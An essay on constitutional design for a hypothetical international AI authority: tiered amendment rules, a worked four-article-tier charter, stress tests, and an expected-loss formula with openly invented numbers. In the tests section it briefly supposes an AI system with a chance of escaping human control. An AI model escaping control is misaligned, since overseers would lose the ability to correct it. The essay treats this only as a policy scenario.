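Most unamendable clauses limit what a government may do. French legislators, for example, can obey the ban on abolishing the republic without taking any action. An AI authority's core mandate would require it to continually find, assess and stop dangerous projects, which takes money, staff and expertise. A ban on repealing the mandate does not provide these resources, so members could leave the text intact while giving the authority too few inspectors and too little money to carry it out.

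Duties are also harder to enforce than limits. A court can void a parliament's vote to abolish a protected principle, but when members neglect a duty, there may be no vote to void. A tribunal can rule that the authority needs more inspectors, but it can't hire them, pay them or make sure they understand the newest models.

Some constitutions do impose duties. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, mentions the labour provisions in American state constitutions, some of which required legislatures to limit working hours, while others only stopped judges from striking down such laws. People drafting an AI charter could easily confuse the two. A clause under which the authority "may inspect data centres" protects inspections from legal challenge but doesn't oblige anyone to carry them out.

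Drafters can reduce the problem by writing part of the mandate as a prohibition. If the charter bans members from building a certain kind of system, a government can comply by doing nothing, and the ban still binds it if the authority has stopped working.

They can also attach a financial penalty to inaction. Oren Perez, in an article for Verfassungsblog, describes stickK, a website where people stake money on a personal goal. They lose it if they admit failure, if their chosen referee reports it, or if they don't report at all. Members of an AI authority could each deposit a year's contributions in advance and forfeit the deposit to the inspectorate if they stopped paying or reporting. That would help with funding, but competence depends on whether good engineers want to work there.

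### Tiered constitutional design

*Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) explains how to combine a protected core with easy change elsewhere. It compares the United States Constitution, which is short, abstract and rigid, with most American state constitutions, which are long, detailed and flexible. A moderate amendment threshold for the whole text can be too high for fixing an unworkable rule on sharing tax revenue and too low to stop a president from taking over the courts. Dixon and Landau would therefore make most provisions fairly easy to amend and put only a few on a higher tier.

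Most amendments to South Africa's 1996 constitution need the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly. Changing the founding values, or the amendment rule itself, requires three-quarters of the Assembly and the support of six provinces.

Dixon and Landau would reserve the higher tier for a "democratic minimum core", meaning what competitive elections require, such as independent courts and a free press. They leave out much that they consider important, because protecting too much would make the constitution rigid again. *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional design?* (2024) adds that strong judicial review is easier to defend for this core, because citizens have far less room for reasonable disagreement about it than about much of the rest of a constitution.

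Informed people still dispute how dangerous advanced AI systems are, but they disagree much less about whether human extinction would be bad. A permanent clause should therefore name the outcome members want to avoid and leave out any theory of what would cause it.

### A charter in four tiers

The charter below is a worked exercise that no government has proposed. It is meant only to be specific enough to test, and it leaves out voting weights and many other things governments would fight over.

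> **Tier 1 (mandate and limits)** Article 1. No member may build, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to build, an AI system that creates a serious risk of human extinction or of permanently ending humanity's ability to govern itself. The Authority shall enforce this rule. Article 2. The Authority may not build such a system, conduct general surveillance of private communications, or punish anyone for criticising it or proposing its abolition. Article 3. No amendment may change Articles 1 to 3 or give anyone the power to change them. No combination of other changes may leave Article 1 without effective enforcement. **Tier 2 (structure)** Article 4. The members meet in an Assembly, advised by a Technical Board of twenty scientists. A Tribunal of fifteen judges, each serving a single nine-year term, settles disputes about this charter, including which tier an amendment belongs to. Article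 5. If the Assembly adopts no budget, the previous year's budget continues. If the Assembly leaves a seat on the Board or Tribunal empty for six months, the President of the International Court of Justice fills it. Article 6. The Assembly may amend Articles 4, 5, 6 and 8 by two three-quarters votes at least two years apart. **Tier 3 (powers)** Article 7. The Authority may inspect data centres, license AI systems above the thresholds in the Annex, and halt unlicensed projects. Article 8. The Assembly may amend Articles 7 and 9 by a two-thirds vote. An amendment that removes a power takes effect only when another means of enforcing Article 1 is ready. **Tier 4 (technical thresholds)** Article 9. The Board may change the thresholds in the Annex by a majority vote. A change lapses after ninety days unless a majority of the Assembly approves it.

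| Tier | Who can change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mandate and limits | Nobody, by amendment | Losing either the duty or the limits could lead to something irreversible |
| 2. Structure | Three-quarters of the Assembly, twice | Whoever controls the Tribunal controls the meaning of Tier 1, but members must be able to repair a broken institution |
| 3. Powers | Two-thirds of the Assembly, with a replacement ready | Methods of enforcement go out of date, but a gap in enforcement is dangerous |
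| 4. Technical thresholds | The Board, then a majority of the Assembly | Numbers may need to change within days |

Article 3 also protects itself from amendment, because otherwise members could remove it first and then change the provisions it protects. Article 8 belongs with the powers, but changing it takes a Tier 2 vote. Otherwise, two-thirds of the members could amend it to let themselves rewrite the provisions on the Tribunal.

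Dixon and Landau usually prefer two tiers, plus a procedure for replacing the whole constitution, because a complicated scheme can confuse citizens and make too many provisions hard to change. This charter has four tiers mainly because it contains technical numbers, which few constitutions do. The lower tiers are meant to make change easier.

Treaties that are hard to amend tend to stay as they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that states have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty and have negotiated new treaties instead. Formal changes to the Biological Weapons Convention are also rare, so its members rely on review conferences every five years, which add non-binding measures.

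The percentages in the charter have to be guesses because, as Dixon and Landau explain, the effect of a voting threshold depends on how votes are divided among parties. A two-thirds rule requires near-consensus where two strong parties compete, but a single dominant party may be able to meet it without negotiating. In the Assembly, a bloc with 70% of the votes could rewrite the authority's powers alone, while two hostile blocs with 45% each might never change anything.

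An amendment threshold set as a fixed share of members also becomes harder to meet as membership grows. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* cites Dixon's calculation that approval by three-quarters of the American states is much harder to get with fifty states than it was with thirteen. To keep the original difficulty, the threshold would have to fall to about 62%, or 31 states instead of the current 38. Founders who expect an AI authority to grow from forty members to 150 could have Article 6 lower the threshold as members join.

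The two-year gap in Article 6 protects the Tribunal against temporary majorities. Dixon and Landau think time limits deserve more attention than scholars have given them, because leaders who want to weaken democracy often depend on a majority that won't last. Dixon repeats the advice in a 2022 post on the legal blog Balkinization, recommending amendment rules that are "time-sensitive" as well as tiered.

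### Broad and narrow mandates

If Article 1 permanently imposed a broader duty, such as "The Authority shall ensure that AI does not cause serious harm," it would repeat the error of Portugal's entrenched economic policy. The duty would cover extinction, but also fraud, unemployment, biased hiring software and addictive chatbots. Member states already disagree about how to handle all of these, and they will want to change their policies as they learn more. Many governments would probably still prefer the broader duty because it sounds more responsible and would be easier to explain to voters.

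An AI-assisted attack that killed fifty million people would breach the narrow version only if the AI system also created a serious risk of extinction or permanent loss of self-government. Members who want the authority to prevent such attacks can add that duty to Tier 3, where a two-thirds majority could later revise it.

A clause on a narrow subject can still be worded broadly. Dixon and Landau argue that a list of specific prohibitions can't protect democracy by itself, because drafters can't foresee every way of attacking it. For example, a government that can't repeal the right to free speech can still take over the media regulator, or weaken the courts and then sue its critics for defamation. A permanent ban on particular training methods would have the same weakness, since engineers could invent one it doesn't cover. Article 1 therefore covers only a few outcomes, but it applies however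 they are caused.

A drawback of general language is that people can argue about what it means. Dixon and Landau accept that the public can rally more easily around a clear rule, such as a limit of one presidential term, than around a phrase like "separation of powers", and they recommend using both kinds of language. In the charter, the ban on punishing critics is a fairly clear rule, so a journalist could recognise a violation without waiting for the Tribunal.

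If Article 1 banned systems "likely" to cause extinction, a developer could argue that a system with a 10% chance of doing so was legal. "Serious risk" would cover that system but give the Tribunal more discretion. Nobody knows how to measure the risk accurately enough to apply a fixed threshold, such as one in a million. The Board could publish its methods for estimating risk and revise them over time, which would keep the uncertain science out of the permanent clause.

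### Four tests

If engineers find a way to train dangerous systems with a tenth of the computation, the Board can lower the licensing threshold by a factor of ten the same week without amending the mandate. The Assembly then has ninety days to approve the new threshold.

A harder case would arise if computation stopped being a useful measure, perhaps because developers had learned to combine many small models that each fell below any sensible threshold. Article 7 refers to "the thresholds in the Annex" without mentioning computation, so the Board could switch to testing what a system can do. If Article 7 specified computation, the switch would need the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly, which might be too divided to agree.

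The charter works less well when a majority wants repeal. Suppose no AI disaster has happened by 2075 and 80% of the members vote to delete Article 1. The Tribunal declares the vote void, so the majority adopts a budget of one dollar instead. Article 5 should prevent this, but as drafted it applies only when the Assembly adopts no budget at all. A better version would require a Tier 2 vote for any budget cut of more than 10% in a year, although a majority could still reduce the budget to about 35% of its original size over ten years.

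The second sentence of Article 3 is meant to address that kind of gradual dismantling. Dixon and Landau describe the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's account of Hungary, whose government defended each of its constitutional changes by pointing to another democracy with a similar rule. Each change looked tolerable alone, but together they made the ruling party very hard to remove. A tribunal that examined each budget cut separately could easily miss the combined effect. Even a tribunal that considered the cuts together would have to decide which one went too far, and it would probably decide late.

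The 80% could also withdraw from the charter, or persuade the remaining members and end it unanimously. The permanent clause would make them do one of these things openly, and more slowly. Dixon and Landau have a similarly modest aim for a protected tier, which is to act as a "speed bump" and deter some attempts. The delay is valuable here only if the majority is wrong about the danger, and after fifty quiet years it might be right.

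In the third test, the authority claims too much power. Its director argues that anybody with rented computers could train a dangerous system, so the authority must read everyone's messages to find out who is planning to. If the charter contained only Article 1, the doctrine of implied powers would give the director a respectable argument. But Article 2 forbids general surveillance of private communications, and it has the same rank as the mandate, so the director can't claim that the mandate overrides it.

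The authority would probably try again with different wording. It might propose to record every large purchase of computer chips and every job run on them, and argue that this isn't surveillance of communications. Such recording seems acceptable for large data centres but not for home computers, and Article 2 doesn't set a boundary between them. The drafters should put a more detailed privacy rule in Tier 2, where members can adapt it to new technology.

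In a harder version of the test, the director is right and only mass surveillance can prevent extinction. Articles 1 and 2 then conflict, and the charter does not rank them. The drafters could add that Article 2 prevails. This would mean accepting some risk of extinction to avoid a more certain loss of freedom, and reasonable people might refuse. The main reason to accept that risk is that the authority would hold most of the evidence about the danger. If it could suspend its limits by reporting an emergency, it would have a strong incentive to report one.

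Finally, the hazard might disappear. If researchers learn to build very capable AI that is dependably safe, the narrow Article 1 would restrict developers very little, because it bans only systems that create a serious risk. Members could then cut the authority's powers and budget, leaving a small office to watch for new dangers. A ban on "serious harm" would never fall out of use in this way, since some AI system will always be causing harm somewhere. However, somebody must certify that the danger has gone, and the people with the most expertise would include inspectors whose jobs depend on the answer.

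A mandate can also go wrong while the hazard remains. Suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of escaping human control but could stop an engineered pandemic that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Article 1 would forbid building the system, although building it would be safer. The members would need to correct the mandate quickly, but Article 3 would stop them unless they all agreed to replace the charter.

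### When a permanent clause is worth having

In the tests, a clause prevents one kind of mistake but causes another, so the founders need a way to compare the two. Members might wrongly try to repeal a mandate that people still need. If such an attempt would succeed without the clause, the expected loss is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the average loss after repeal. A clause that blocks a share *b* of these attempts reduces the expected loss by that share.

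Members might also need to correct a bad mandate. If the clause blocks a share *c* of needed corrections, it adds a cost equal to that share, multiplied by the probability that a correction is needed and by the harm of keeping the bad mandate. The founders should entrench the mandate if the saving is larger than the cost:

*b* × P(wrongful repeal attempt) × L(catastrophe) > *c* × P(needed correction) × L(bad mandate)

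L(catastrophe) is an expected loss, because a wrongful repeal may turn out to be harmless. If one wrongful repeal in ten leads to a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, L(catastrophe) is 100.

These invented numbers for the next century illustrate the rule. The chance that members will wrongly try to repeal the mandate is 10%, and L(catastrophe) is 100. The chance that the mandate will need correcting is 20%, and leaving it uncorrected would mean a loss of 20. The clause blocks half of wrongful repeals and 80% of needed corrections. It blocks more of the corrections because members with honest reasons for a change are more likely to respect the clause, while those determined to get rid of the mandate will look for ways around it.

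The saving is 0.5 × 0.10 × 100 = 5, and the cost is 0.8 × 0.20 × 20 = 3.2, so the clause is worth having. Fairly small changes reverse the answer:

| Case | Changed value | Saving | Cost | Entrench? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | None | 5 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Broad mandate | P(needed correction) = 0.5 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Captured tribunal | *b* = 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 | No |
| Dangerous authority | L(bad mandate) = 100 | 5 | 16 | No |

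A broad mandate makes more claims that could turn out to be wrong, so it is more likely to need correcting. If the other values stay the same, the clause is no longer worthwhile when the probability that the mandate will need correcting exceeds about 31%.

The captured-tribunal case assumes that the judges allow wrongful repeals but still block good corrections. That could happen if governments appointed judges who also wanted to end the mandate. A tribunal that was simply weak would block fewer corrections too. If both shares fell by the same proportion, to *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.32, the loss would be only 1.28, and the clause would still be worth having.

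The enormous stakes of extinction don't settle by themselves whether a clause should be permanent. Somebody convinced that extinction is incomparably bad might set L(catastrophe) at a million. The saving would then be 50,000, and nearly any permanent clause would pass the rule, however carelessly drafted. But a bad mandate could also do irreversible harm, by blocking a defence against a pandemic or by protecting an authority that became a dictatorship. If the two losses are equally large, they cancel out, and the clause fails because 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 is less than 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16.

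In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) argues that the costs of adjusting to a new law can make simple majority rule harmful even when voters are rational. He sees entrenchment as a second-best remedy when bargaining is hard, as it surely would be among a hundred governments. If the cost depends on how much the law changes, the case for entrenchment is stronger than scholars had realised. If every change carries the same cost, the case is weaker, because outdated laws then need one major change and entrenchment encourages only minor ones.

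Both situations could arise under an AI charter. Adjusting a licensing threshold costs developers more the further it moves. Replacing the whole inspection system, with new equipment and retrained staff, has a large fixed cost, so members would want to do it rarely and thoroughly. The expected-loss rule doesn't account for the size of a change because it treats a correction as something that either happens or doesn't. Members who can't agree on the major change they need might pass a weak substitute and consider the problem solved.

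None of the probabilities in the rule is known, so two honest founders could guess differently and reach opposite conclusions. The rule still helps them find out what they disagree about. If one fears that members will grow complacent and the other fears the authority itself, better drafting of the limits in Article 2 may satisfy the second founder without weakening the mandate.

### Who would interpret the core

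Article 4 lets the Tribunal decide which tier an amendment belongs to. Ecuador's constitution gives its Constitutional Court the same job. In 2014, when President Rafael Correa wanted to abolish presidential term limits, the Court ruled that he could use the easiest procedure, which needed only the votes of a Congress he controlled. The Court reasoned in part that ending term limits expanded the rights of voters and candidates.

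Dixon and Landau explain that, under this reasoning, his successor, Lenín Moreno, might have needed a constituent assembly to restore the limits, because restoring them could have counted as a restriction of rights. Moreno called a referendum before the Court could rule on it, and in 2018 voters restored the limits. Governments could use the same reasoning to weaken an AI charter by presenting cuts to inspections as a way to strengthen the privacy protected by Article 2.

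The judges also need clear authority in the text. In 2011 Hungary's Constitutional Court declined to void amendments that reduced its own jurisdiction, citing the lack of an eternity clause as one reason. Dixon and Landau think clearer authority might have made the judges bolder. An express clause would at least keep reluctant judges from citing its absence, although it could not have stopped Hungary's government from replacing the whole constitution, as it did that year.

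Dixon and Landau suggest that judges defining the core of democracy should look at what other democracies do. Colombia's court did this when it observed that very few presidential systems allow more than two four-year terms. A tribunal interpreting "serious risk" would have no comparable practice to consult. It would depend on scientists, and a panel of lawyers is poorly placed to choose between them when they disagree.

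One solution is for the Board to publish findings about what a system can do and how risky it is, and for the Tribunal to decide whether those findings bring the system under Article 1. The Tribunal might need ten of its fifteen judges to void an amendment, which would leave close cases to the Assembly. This threshold would lower both *b* and *c* in the expected-loss rule, and would be worth adopting if the judges made most of their mistakes in close cases, which seems likely.

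Drafters could also record what they disagreed about. *Living constitutions*, a paper on the written principles that guide AI models, proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and printing the minority's wording beside the majority's where a dispute persists. The same people should draft both versions, so that both are equally well written. An AI charter might note, for example, that some founders wanted Article 1 to cover any attack that killed a tenth of humanity. A later tribunal would then know that the founders had considered this wording and left it out, so it could not easily claim that they had meant Article 1 to cover such attacks.

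### Limits on the authority

The charter gives the mandate and the limits on the authority equal protection. If the mandate were permanent but the limits could be repealed, a frightened majority could remove the limits in a crisis, leaving later members with an institution they could neither restrain nor abolish. The authority could also argue that a duty in Tier 1 outranks a limit in Tier 2. A founder might still want Article 2 on a lower tier because surveillance technology changes as fast as AI does, but moving it there would be a mistake if the mandate stayed permanent.

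The expected-loss rule supports the same conclusion. With the invented numbers, entrenching the mandate is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad mandate would be less than about 31 units. Limits that keep the authority from becoming dangerous do the most to keep that loss low. If a later majority can remove them, the founders can't rely on the assumed loss of 20 units when they decide to make the mandate permanent.

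Only the limits that keep people able to find out what the authority is doing, criticise it and take away its powers need the highest protection. Rules on how long inspectors may keep data, or which officials may enter a laboratory, matter a good deal but will need revision. They fit better in Tier 2, where a majority would need two votes and two years to weaken them.

### A release route or an absolute ban

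Despite Article 3, the members can still end or replace the treaty if they all agree. In effect, the article requires unanimity, which becomes harder to reach as more members join. If each government independently had a 98% chance of approving a good correction, 30 members would all approve it about 55% of the time, but 150 members would do so only about 5% of the time. The real chances would differ because governments influence one another, but one stubborn or bribed member could always block the change.

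An absolute ban on amendment also leaves people unsure what they may lawfully do. When opponents accused President Zelaya of Honduras of trying to evade the ban on re-election, he and his allies sometimes replied that democracy must allow some way to make fundamental changes. Dixon and Landau think the clause arguably added to both sides' frustration because it gave them no procedure they could both accept. Dixon and Landau usually prefer a very demanding amendment procedure to forcing people to replace the whole constitution.

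The drafters could therefore replace Article 3 with this:

> Article 3. The members may change Articles 1 to 3 only by two nine-tenths votes at least seven years apart. Each proposal must concern a single subject. Before each vote, the Board must publish its estimate of the risks of making the change and of not making it. A government may vote for the change only if its national legislature has approved it. No other amendment may change Articles 1 to 3 or give anyone the power to change them. No combination of other changes may leave Article 1 without effective enforcement.

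The single-subject rule stops governments from attaching repeal to something popular, such as a cut in contributions. Dixon and Landau think such rules may help against leaders who bundle harmful changes with attractive ones, though they admit nobody has tested this. Approval by national legislatures replaces a referendum, which an organisation of states can't easily hold. In 2007 Venezuelan voters rejected President Hugo Chávez's reform package, which would have abolished presidential term limits, although he was popular. Two years later they approved a narrower proposal to end the limits, so the first referendum only delayed the change.

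In the invented example, an absolute ban gives a net benefit of 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. If the release route halves the share of needed corrections that the clause blocks, from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss from blocked corrections falls from 3.2 to 1.6. The release route is then better than the ban as long as it blocks more than 34% of wrongful repeals, compared with 50% for the ban. That seems achievable with a nine-tenths rule, since sixteen of 150 members could stop a repeal.

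The seven-year wait is the most doubtful part. Like any delay, it would do little against slowly growing complacency, and it could be disastrous if members urgently needed an exception to Article 1, as in the pandemic example. The drafters could allow a nine-tenths vote to suspend Article 1 for one named project for six months, under the Board's supervision. Governments that wanted to build a forbidden system would then try to pass it off as an emergency project, and sixteen members would have to be willing to block them.
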